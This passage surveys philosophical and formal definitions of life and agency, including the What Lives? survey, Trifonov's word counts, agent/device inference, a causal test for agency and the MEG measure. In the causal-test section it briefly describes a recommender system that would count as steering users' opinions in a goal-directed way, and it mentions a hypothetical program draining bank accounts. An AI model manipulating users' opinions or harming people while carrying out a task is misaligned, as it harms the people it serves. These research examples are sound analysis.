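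Scientists use diagnostic definitions to decide what signs to look for when they cannot examine a possible organism directly. Planets around other stars are too far away for a lander, but when one passes in front of its star, some of the starlight shines through its atmosphere. Gases in the atmosphere absorb particular colours of this light, so astronomers can try to identify them. They assume that anything alive has a metabolism that gives off gases. They also need to know about the planet's chemistry, because volcanoes or other non-living processes might make the same gases. Knuuttila and Loettgers leave open whether such a minimal description is a definition. It does not need to be one in the strict sense, since astronomers can use metabolism as a clue without deciding whether it is sufficient for life.

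Schoenmakers uses the idea of definitions as tools to answer the critics as a group. He sorts their complaints into five types:

- **Arbitrary:** Szostak thinks that where to draw the boundary of life is an arbitrary choice, and Machery that the choice between disciplines' definitions is.
- **Useless:** Szostak and Hengeveld say that definitions do not help scientists explain anything.
- **Impossible:** Benovsky denies that there is a property to define, and Machery argues that the folk concept has no definition.
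- **Harmful:** Hengeveld and Cleland fear that a fixed definition will make scientists overlook things.
- **Premature:** Cleland thinks a definition needs a theory that nobody has yet.

According to Schoenmakers, all these critics assume that a definition of life must be theoretical. A working definition only has to help a group of scientists reach a particular goal, and it can do that before anyone has a general theory. Different groups can also use different definitions, so a single definition is less likely to make everyone overlook the unexpected.

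Schoenmakers's main example comes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where scientists wanted to find the smallest set of genes a cell could live on. They cut the genome of a bacterium from 985 genes to 473 and put it into the emptied cell of a related species, which could still grow and divide. To decide which genes were essential, they had to decide what the cell must be able to do. They chose growth and division in the laboratory, so they could discard genes that would only have helped a wild bacterium survive drought or attack by viruses. Of the genes that remained, 79 had unknown functions. Schoenmakers takes this as evidence that a working definition can lead to unexpected discoveries.

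He also uses Szostak's own work to argue against his scepticism. Szostak and the chemist Sheref Mansy assumed that life requires a distinct unit on which selection can act and a way to pass on information. This assumption led them to study fatty membranes that enclose RNA. In 2008 they reported compartments that took in the building blocks of a genetic molecule and added them to a strand inside.

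These examples show that scientists need a clear goal, but the goal may not have to be a definition of life. The Venter Institute's scientists never proposed growth and division as a definition. They could have described their project as a search for the smallest genome that lets a cell grow and divide, without mentioning life, and made the same cuts. Szostak could likewise say he was trying to build a compartment containing a molecule that copies itself. Spacek recommended this sort of description when he argued that astrobiologists should drop the word "life". Schoenmakers can answer that the scientists chose these goals because they associated them with life. That is probably true, but an idea of what is important about living things can inspire an experiment without being a definition.

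Other philosophers object to treating definitions merely as tools. In 2021 Alba Amilburu argued, with Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, who had helped develop the 2004 "universal definition", that purely practical definitions cannot separate living from non-living things or help to unify biology, and so do not bring scientists closer to understanding what life is. Schoenmakers replies that biologists have discovered a great deal without a unified theory or an agreed boundary. He measures progress mainly by how well scientists can predict and control things, and by that standard the minimal cell was an advance whether or not life consists in growth and division.

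Schoenmakers admits that this will not satisfy anyone who believes there is one true definition of life. It also does not settle the dispute about strong artificial life. Artificial life researchers could adopt a definition that includes Tierra's programs because it suits their experiments, and astrobiologists could adopt one that excludes them, but a group's decision to adopt a definition gives outsiders no reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about stipulating that life is "carbon-based reproducing entities", which would exclude silicon-based life without persuading anyone who found the definition unintuitive. Ray wanted to show that his programs were alive, and Boden denied it, so their disagreement was not only about which definition would be convenient for people who study programs.

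## How far the definitions still disagree

Ray and Boden disagreed about whether particular programs were alive. Comparing verdicts on particular things is a good way to see how far apart two definitions are, so the table below applies four definitions to the six test cases. The strict list requires a thing to meet every item on Farmer and Belin's list itself, regardless of what its relatives can do.

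| Test case | Strict list | NASA definition | Autopoiesis | Supple adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | No: founds no lineage | Not by itself: only populations evolve | Yes: makes its own parts and boundary | Yes: an adapting population produced it |
| Virus | No: has no metabolism | Disputed: evolves only with a host's machinery | No: the host cell makes its parts | Borderline: needs other organisms to reproduce |
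| Candle flame | No: stores no description of itself | No: has no heredity | No: builds no boundary | No: has no goals to adapt towards |
| Crystal | No: has no metabolism | No: builds up no inherited variation | No: does not make its own molecules | No, unless a population of crystals keeps adapting |
| Tierran program | Disputed: may have no metabolism | No: is not chemical | No: does not exist in physical space | Possibly: depends on whether Tierra keeps producing new adaptations |
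| Market economy | No: does not reproduce | No: is not a chemical system | No: does not produce the people in it | Yes, if it keeps producing new adaptations |

All four definitions exclude the flame and the ordinary crystal. None of the six cases is alive under all four unless the list and the NASA definition make an allowance for the mule's fertile relatives, as Farmer and Belin, and Joyce, were willing to do. With that allowance, the mule passes all four, and the definitions disagree only about the virus, the program and the market. The virus and the program are among the cases that people most wanted a definition to settle.

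The definitions also exclude the flame for different reasons, so they might disagree about something less familiar. Suppose a lander found a flame-like reaction that built its own membrane but passed nothing on to later reactions. It could meet the autopoietic definition but would fail NASA's.

Brack (2025) writes in *Reflections on Keywords* that definitions of life often conflict, while Kee and McCrum (2026) write in *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* that many of them strongly overlap, often unintentionally. Both can be right, because definitions can share most of their ideas and still differ on what counts as alive. Several researchers have tried to measure how much the definitions overlap.

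### Counting definitions and words

The simplest measure of disagreement is the number of definitions. The biologist Radu Popa, who collected them for the book *Between Necessity and Probability* (2004), eventually found several hundred. But the count is a poor measure, because differently worded definitions can cover the same things. People can also accept the same words and mean different things by them, as Joyce and Benner did with "self-sustaining".

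Edward Trifonov, a biologist at the University of Haifa, thought the definitions had an underlying similarity. According to Txchnologist (2012), he believed their authors could probably reach a consensus if they could meet, though some had lived two centuries apart. In *Vocabulary of Definitions of Life Suggests a Definition*, Trifonov (2011) compared their vocabulary instead. He took 123 definitions, counted the words in them and sorted the defining terms into nine groups by meaning. He concluded that two of the groups, reproduction and variation, were enough for a short definition of life that covered the rest, "self-reproduction with variations".

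Trifonov's word counts do not establish a consensus. If half the definitions required metabolism and the other half required evolution, both words would be common, but the definitions would not agree. A word could also appear in every definition but be essential to few of them. Trifonov then reduced nine groups to two by arguing about which ideas were needed, not by counting. Zhuravlev (2012) objected that the later analyses in the paper had nothing to do with word counts. He also pointed out that many of the definitions use "life" and "organism" as synonyms. The collection therefore mixes definitions of a form of life with definitions of an individual. The difference matters because a requirement to reproduce can fit a form of life but exclude an individual, such as a sterile mule.

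*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) objects that Trifonov's formula defines life only in evolutionary terms. Someone who defines life as autopoiesis would not recognise the formula as a summary of their position.

The formula is also loose enough to fit some surprising cases. Kee and McCrum claim that the long-term behaviour of Conway's Game of Life "perfectly" captures it. The game is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Kee and McCrum measured how long random starting patterns kept changing before they vanished or began to repeat. Patterns kept changing far longer in the Game of Life than under any of 1,000 other sets of rules. But a pattern that keeps changing is not necessarily copying itself, so their result seems to show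 persistence rather than reproduction.

Christophe Malaterre and Jean-François Chartier looked at what scientists write about particular entities rather than at definitions. For *Beyond categorical definitions of life* (2019), they used text-mining software on more than 30,000 articles about bacteria, archaea, viruses, phages (viruses that infect bacteria), prions, plasmids and adenine, one of the bases in DNA. The software found eight groups of properties. Two concerned metabolism and catalysis, and one each concerned genetics, evolvability and structure. The other three, which Malaterre and Chartier had not expected, concerned interactions with the environment. Viruses came out as less alive than bacteria.

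The "lifeness signatures" described earlier come from this research. They can give people with different definitions a shared description of what a virus does, but those people mostly agreed about that already. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* suggests that the important threshold on each dimension is a score of 1, and that higher scores only distinguish clearly living things from one another. People still have to decide what earns a 1, and those who disagree about whether viruses are alive may disagree about that too.

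### The *What Lives?* survey

In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) tried to map the disagreement by collecting new definitions. They emailed biologists, physicists, computer scientists and others who had published relevant work, asking for a definition of life in about three sentences or an argument that there could not be one. They received 68 answers, including one each from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Michael Levin of Tufts University, who both co-wrote the study. Forty-one respondents worked in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom.

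The answers varied widely. David Krakauer defined life as "autonomous problem-solving matter", František Baluška as "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", and Richard Watson as "the pattern and process of love".

Bender and colleagues first sorted the definitions by hand, allowing each to count under several themes. They listed 21 under self-organisation and other dynamics, 18 under thermodynamics, 17 under autonomy, agency or goals, and 14 under replication, evolution or heredity. Every theme included fewer than a third of the definitions.

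These counts are rough. George Ellis's definition begins "any open system that reproduces", but it isn't in the replication group. The 17 who appeal to autonomy, agency or goals include Arthur Lander, who wrote about the kind of automatic control engineers study, but not Levin, who described living things as "agential patterns". Still, agency seems from these counts to be common in recent definitions of life, which is a problem if agency is no easier to define than life.

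Bender and colleagues then used three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to compare every pair of definitions. The models scored each pair from −1, for fundamentally incompatible definitions, to 1, for definitions that agreed in both their main and secondary ideas. A score of 0 meant the definitions were independent. Each model scored each pair three times in each order, and the final score, r, was the average of all 18 ratings.

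The researchers converted each score r into a distance, d = √(2(1 − r)), which is 0 when r is 1, about 1.4 when r is 0, and 2 when r is −1. They then grouped the definitions by hierarchical clustering, the method Abbott and Persson used, and stopped when further merging would have combined substantially different views. This left eight clusters, and Claude wrote a title and a consensus definition for each.

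| Cluster | Definitions | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A system that maintains itself and uses information to pursue goals |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | A bounded system that organises itself using a flow of energy |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A system that reproduces and stays out of equilibrium |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A pattern that recreates itself through its relationships |
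| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions are only tools for particular purposes |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information that copies itself |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | Being alive depends on how observers classify things |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement and exchange that depend on earlier life |

The two largest clusters overlap and contain 45 of the 68 definitions, or 66 per cent. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign of emerging consensus on accounts that combine physical principles, information processing and agency.

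Bender and colleagues also report that 54 per cent of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree. Daniel McShea's answer is the clearest example. He thought earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little, and rocks negligibly. But many of the definitions do not mention degrees. Andy Adamatzky's complete answer was "Reproduction. with mutations." Bender and colleagues do not explain how they classified answers like this one, so the 54 per cent may partly reflect their own interpretation. Even if the figure is accurate, the respondents were almost evenly divided on whether life comes in degrees.

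### Overlap or convergence?

Language models can recognise a denial, which gives them a clear advantage over word counts. Ricard Solé wrote that the features of life "might not be associated with replication". A word count would record that as support for replication, but a model can identify it as closer to the opposite. The three models' scores also correlated fairly well with one another (0.73 to 0.81), so they were not random. The models may share biases, though, since developers train them on much of the same text.

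But the scores show little agreement between the experts overall. The average over all pairs was 0.22, within the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that the models' instructions described as "slight overlap in secondary elements". Even within clusters, the average was 0.51, at the bottom of the range for significant overlap with some differences.

The clusters also depend on which model does the scoring. Claude's scores produced seven clusters, and the other two models' scores produced 11 each. Any two models' groupings agreed on whether to put a pair of definitions together for 71 to 76 per cent of pairs, which Bender and colleagues consider high. But most pairs are apart in any grouping with this many clusters. With clusters the size of the final eight, 77 per cent of pairs are apart, and two unrelated groupings would agree on about 64 per cent of pairs by chance. This comparison is rough because each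 model's clusters had different sizes, but it makes the agreement look modest. The overall stability, meaning the share of pairs treated the same way every time, was 53.7 per cent.

The supplement to the version that Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) published in *Biological Theory* lists the members of each model's clusters. One model put Chris Adami in a cluster of three called "Self-Replicating Systems", with Adamatzky and Rita Pizzi. Another put him in a cluster of nine called "Informational Emergence", without either of them. The first grouping hides a disagreement about whether the programs in Ray's Tierra are alive. Adami defines life as information that can replicate itself, which could include them, whereas Pizzi says that DNA distinguishes life.

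Claude's largest cluster, "Cognitive Agency", has 25 members, the same number as in the preprint, and they disagree about several of the test cases. Paco Calvo allows for life with artificial components in virtual environments, while Sonia Sultan requires a "naturally occurring system", so they would disagree about whether a digital organism is alive. A sterile mule would fail Ellis's definition, which requires reproduction, but meet Francis Heylighen's, which requires only a network of processes that acts to maintain itself.

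The cluster includes people who declined to define life. McShea thought biology was not ready for a definition, and Wesley Wong suggested that researchers might not need a single definition. Yet the consensus Claude wrote for the cluster describes life as a self-maintaining process with "purposeful agency". Sorting by hand identified seven people who opposed a strong definition, but the combined analysis put at most three of them in its cluster of sceptics.

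This looks more like overlapping vocabulary than agreement about what is alive. The overlap may still be informative, since people who keep mentioning self-maintenance and goals probably think they matter. But it differs from the overlap Trifonov found. Claude counted self-maintenance in 17 definitions in its largest cluster, agency in 15 and reproduction in only eight. (It counted out of 23, although the cluster has 25 members.) The features that definitions seem to share therefore depend partly on whose definitions someone collects.

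Bender and colleagues chose the respondents by hand and say that the sample does not represent any field. Levin's own definition describes living things as "cognitive systems", and the largest cluster was about cognition and goals. Researchers with other interests might have invited different people and found a different centre among the definitions.

People from a single field might not have agreed either. *What is (synthetic) life?* reports that interviews in synthetic biology revealed four basic concepts of life: a series of stages based on a list of properties, a continuous process that nobody can define, a general principle that nobody has discovered yet, and an intuitive idea that depends on the observer. This disagreement is about what kind of question "What is life?" is, so it goes deeper than whether to define life by metabolism or by evolution.

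Bender and colleagues also plotted the definitions on a map, with similar ones close together. The definitions change gradually across the map, from observer-dependent to objective in one direction and from processes to physical things in the other. They conclude that apparent disagreements are complementary positions in a single space. But the models had scored the definitions on a continuous scale, so a fairly continuous map is not surprising. A continuous map also doesn't remove a disagreement, just as jurors whose reasons differ only by degrees must still vote guilty or not guilty.

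The survey did not include another concept for comparison, so it is also hard to know whether this much disagreement is unusual. The Santa Fe Institute's *What is science?* describes a study in which scientists disagreed more than members of the public did about what science is and what it is for. Scientists may therefore disagree about many broad concepts, not only life.

The survey is hard to read as evidence of convergence, mainly because it collected answers only once and so could not show whether experts were moving closer together. Bender and colleagues contrast their approach with Delphi studies, in which experts see each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Bender and colleagues let respondents check that their definitions were correctly attributed, but strongly discouraged changes because respondents had by then seen some of the other answers. This kept the answers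 independent, but it also removed a chance to find out whether reading other people's definitions changed anyone's mind.

### The contributors' conversation

Some of the respondents did discuss their definitions with each other by email. *Defining Life: A Conversation* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026), published in a special issue of the journal *Organisms*, is a nearly verbatim transcript of those emails. Its 33 authors include 32 of the people who had supplied definitions. They describe the exchange as full of clarifications, disagreements and challenges, and write that experts still disagree about the definition of life, and even about whether a definition is possible or useful. Levin and Karina Kofman, who co-wrote both papers, suggested an emerging consensus in the first but reported continued disagreement in the second.

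The definitions these people had submitted differ considerably. William Ratcliff's is almost the NASA definition, but requires open-ended evolution. It keeps the word "chemical", so it excludes a Tierran program that Adami's might include. Nick Lane considered a formal definition unhelpful, because living is a process over time and any line across a continuum is arbitrary. He would therefore object to any line Ratcliff and Adami might agree on, whether or not it required life to be chemical.

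*A Valid Theory of Life* (Hossaini, 2026), an introduction to the special issue, argues that otherwise opposed positions often share conceptual errors, above all a hidden dualism. If that is correct, progress might require experts to give up some of what they agree on rather than build a consensus on it.

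## Competing definitions of agency

Several experts in the *What Lives?* survey defined life partly by agency, roughly the capacity to act towards goals, but agency also has competing definitions. Some list the features of an agent, as textbooks do for life, and others start from self-maintenance, as the autopoietic definition of life does. AI researchers have added definitions based on prediction and on cause and effect. These give more precise answers about what counts as an agent, but the answers sometimes differ.

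### Lists of features

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak and a strong notion of agency. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy, which means that it runs without step-by-step control
- social ability, which means that it communicates with others
- reactivity, which means that it perceives its surroundings and responds in time
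- pro-activeness, which means that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals

The strong notion adds human traits such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) report that AI researchers mostly inherited the weak notion and focused on autonomy and goals.

Other lists soon appeared. Bent (2025) writes in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that some researchers also required agents to be mobile, truthful, benevolent or rational, and that a 1999 textbook reported general agreement only about autonomy. Wooldridge and Jennings had already noticed that nobody could produce a universally accepted definition. They did not think this was necessarily a problem, but they warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

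Lists of an agent's features, like lists of life's properties, do not specify how much of each feature is enough. For example, Bent reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes agents as autonomous systems that perceive their surroundings, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. But the textbook also ranks agents by sophistication, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives a thermostat as a standard example of the lowest rank, the "simple reflex agent". A thermostat does not create goals and hardly adapts to change, so it is an agent by the ranking but apparently not by the description.

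### Self-maintenance

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that starts from organisms instead of computers. It has three main conditions. An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. Its relationship with those surroundings must be asymmetrical, in that the agent is the source of its own actions and does not merely react. And it must regulate its actions according to norms, by which they can succeed or fail.

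*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the asymmetry with a wall and a bird. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball, whereas a bird starts the movement itself when it flaps its wings.

The original definition is close to autopoiesis, because the agent has to set itself apart from its surroundings and its norms come from its need to keep going. A bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to meet all three conditions, since it makes its own membrane, powers its own movement and will die if it does not find food. A chess program does not meet them, because winning or losing has no effect on whether it keeps running.

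Defining agency by self-maintenance explains where goals come from, which the feature lists do not. But it excludes many systems that AI researchers worry about. A program that emptied bank accounts to carry out a badly worded instruction would be dangerous whether or not it maintained itself. Defenders could reply that such a program only carries out other people's goals, but the people it harmed would still want to predict its behavior.

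A definition of agency based on self-maintenance can also include too much. Adlam and colleagues describe Michael Levin's argument that even memories can be agents, since a traumatic memory can persist despite a person's efforts to suppress it, much as an organism resists disruption. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde could exclude the memory by denying that it is a separate individual, but they would then have to explain why a pattern in a brain is less of an individual than a cell in a body.

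### The observer's stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. For Dennett, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

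In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) illustrate the idea with three cases. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain this path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when the room is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo played well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

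Orseau and colleagues then turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves one square at a time. A "device" chooses each move from what is in front of it and the move it made last. An "agent" tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. For each kind of description, the researchers averaged over all the versions they allowed, to find how probable the observed moves would be. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

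P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the moves if the triangle is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device.

In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. A was e⁻¹¹·³¹, or about 1.2 in 100,000, and D was e⁻¹⁸·¹⁶, or about 1.3 in 100 million. Both were small because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but A was about 940 times as large as D, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was 940/941, or 99.9 per cent. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability was only 8 per cent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because it would have been so unlikely to reach that balloon by accident.

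These probabilities depend on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the triangle is facing right and moves ten squares across empty floor, straight towards a balloon it has not yet reached, with the other three balloons behind it. The formulas in *Agents and Devices* give D as 1/286. Averaging over all possible error rates gives ten perfect moves a probability of 1/11, and each of the four balloons has a prior probability of 1/4, so A is about 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 87 per cent. If the observer had allowed for 40 equally likely goals, A would be about 1/440, and the probability would fall to 39 per cent for the same movement.

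Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases as well as the system's behaviour. A more serious objection is that their method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do.

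### A causal test

Zachary Kenton and colleagues raised the case of the rock in *Discovering Agents*, the causal study mentioned at the start. They proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

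Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

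An experimenter can change how the world works and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice usually makes the mouse slide in the opposite direction from the one it chose. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* changes one such fact while holding the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's policy changes. To find out what the mouse wants, the algorithm also checks which outcomes the mouse still responds to when those outcomes no longer affect anything else.

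The causal test can expose goals that designers did not intend. Some researchers had proposed training a recommender system on the clicks predicted by a model of its users, to remove any incentive to change their opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that designers usually build such a model from data on real users' behavior. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the trained system's policy. The system would therefore count as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way under the test.

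A thermostat shows the main difficulty with the test. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Bedau similarly counted the mule as alive because an evolving population had produced it. But this reasoning applies very widely. Engineers would have built a longer bridge over a wider river, so a bridge together with its engineers also passes the test, even though the bridge contributes nothing to the result.

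Two of Kenton's co-authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, went on to develop a measure meant to correct some of the causal test's faults. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the test to define "functional agency".

### Goal-directedness as a quantity

The causal test requires researchers to label some variables as "mechanisms", which describe how the world works, but provides no rule for choosing them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, showed that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the model includes labelled mechanisms but not if it omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. The test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas Dennett thought of agency as a matter of degree.

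MacDermott and colleagues went back to Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction, and measured how useful. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with policy π and a proposed goal, it is

MEG(π) = maxₘ E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers each decision D that the system makes, where s is the information available to it at the time and n is its number of options. The first logarithm is the score for a prediction, m, based on the goal, and the second is the score for guessing at random. There is one prediction m for each level of success the system could achieve. Each assumes that the system behaves as randomly as possible while still achieving that level, which allows for imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. E_π averages over what the system actually does, and MEG uses the prediction that scores best.

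Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. This prediction's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a goal-directedness of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

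MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. They also tested it on a simulated walker that had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. A perfect walker scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 18.9 when it was four squares long, because success was easier and so weaker evidence that the walker was pursuing the goal. When the researchers used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the walker's behavior, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35 for all the goal areas they tried. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior looked as if those squares were its only goal.

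This is a problem for anyone trying to identify a system's true goal, because a narrower goal can predict its behaviour just as well or better. The choice of which outcomes to measure matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if its goal is defined as taking exactly the actions it takes. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. But if researchers fail to measure the outcome a system pursues, its score can be misleadingly low.

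Unlike the causal test, MEG uses only the situations the system normally encounters, so two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after changing the environment, as in the causal test, might fix this, but they left that for later work.

### Four systems under five definitions

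Four familiar systems show how much the choice of definition matters. The people who proposed the definitions did not discuss every case, so several entries in the table are judgements about how a definition would apply.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Language model acting as a software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak notion (Wooldridge and Jennings) | No: has no social ability | No: is not a computer system | Doubtful: acts only when it is its turn | Yes, if it takes the initiative |
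| Self-maintenance | No: does not keep itself going | Yes: acts to keep itself alive | No: does not need to win | No: does not keep itself going |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline: both descriptions are simple | Unclear: a short rule may predict its swimming | Yes: "it wants to win" is simpler than its code | Usually yes, if its goal is easy to state |
| Causal test | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Mostly not alone, but yes with its evolution | Depends on how it chooses moves | Often yes: changes its plan if its tools change |
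| MEG | Some, towards a steady temperature | Some, towards food | High, towards winning | Depends on the outcomes measured |

The bacterium fits the two definitions in the middle of the table less well than one might expect. Many bacteria find food by changing direction less often when its concentration is rising. That rule is about as short as "it wants sugar", so describing the bacterium as a device may work just as well as crediting it with a desire. If the sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, but its descendants might evolve to avoid it. By the causal test, then, most of the agency belongs to the bacterium together with natural selection.

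A chess program that works out its moves from the rules will play differently as soon as someone gives it new rules, but a neural network trained on ordinary chess will not until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues thought that most trained policies were not agents by themselves because these policies do not adapt without retraining. They counted humans as agents partly because one can tell a human that the consequences of an action have changed. One can also tell a language model, and it will often adjust its plan without retraining.

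The scores in the last row are not directly comparable because the maximum MEG for a decision is the logarithm of the number of options. Over 40 on/off decisions, a thermostat can score at most 40 × log 2, or about 28, while a chess program choosing among 30 moves 40 times could score up to 136. A higher score may therefore mean only that a system has more options.

A bacterium is the only system in the table that passes the self-maintenance definition, and it fails the weak notion only because it is not a computer. A chess program that wins nearly every game shows some of the strongest evidence of a goal, but it fails the self-maintenance definition completely. One possible explanation is that "agency" covers several different things. Another is that each definition includes choices the table does not show, such as where the system ends and which outcomes matter.

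### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue for the second explanation. They say nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count. They split the 2009 definition into four conditions and argue that each depends on such a choice.

What counts as the individual depends on where the observer draws the boundary. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. What counts as the source of an action also depends on which variables the observer includes, and *Discovering Agents* acknowledged that this is true of its own test.

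Whether a system has goals depends on which goals count as meaningful. If any goal counts, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem, because any behaviour is consistent with not caring about anything. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that responds differently to different situations is adaptive in one sense, but in another sense it is a fixed rule.

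The case for each condition is convincing, but it does not show that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues also claim. Speed depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger sitting on a moving train is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but physicists agree about the passenger's speed because they can convert it from one frame to another. Nobody can yet convert between frames for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of a frame and no settled way of choosing one, though they suggest preferring frames that explain and predict well. Until someone supplies these, two researchers can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without either having made a mistake.

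In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the view because it would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. They propose looking inside the system instead, and sort systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory and pass information on without changing it in any important way. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule and may have a memory. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

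Their own examples suggest that it is hard to avoid choosing a frame. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are the same thing. An on/off thermostat turns every temperature below its setting into the same signal, so nobody could work out the temperature from the signal, which puts it in Class II by their criteria. A language model is harder to classify because the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Abel and colleagues would expect. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, but it reads back a growing record of its own actions. If that record is part of the system, the way the system responds changes with experience, whereas if the record is only an input, the model applies the same rule throughout.

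### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about goals alone in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that measures such as MEG show how well a chosen model fits a system, rather than detecting a property of the system itself.

Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so nothing it does is better than wandering at random for getting cheese. MEG is therefore zero whatever the mouse does, which seems right, since its behaviour provides no evidence that it wants cheese. They partly concede this and describe such problems as technical ones that researchers could easily fix.

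Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food today but not tomorrow. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and the same behaviour will often fit both. In the cliff experiment, for example, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the walker had been given. Researchers could move the cheese or offer olives to narrow down the possibilities, but there are always more possible goals than experiments to tell them apart.

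Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats everything except the system as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do. One mouse might walk away as a bluff, or because it has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can deal with such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This practical limit is serious for software agents that deal with people and with each other, but it does not show that a system has no goals.

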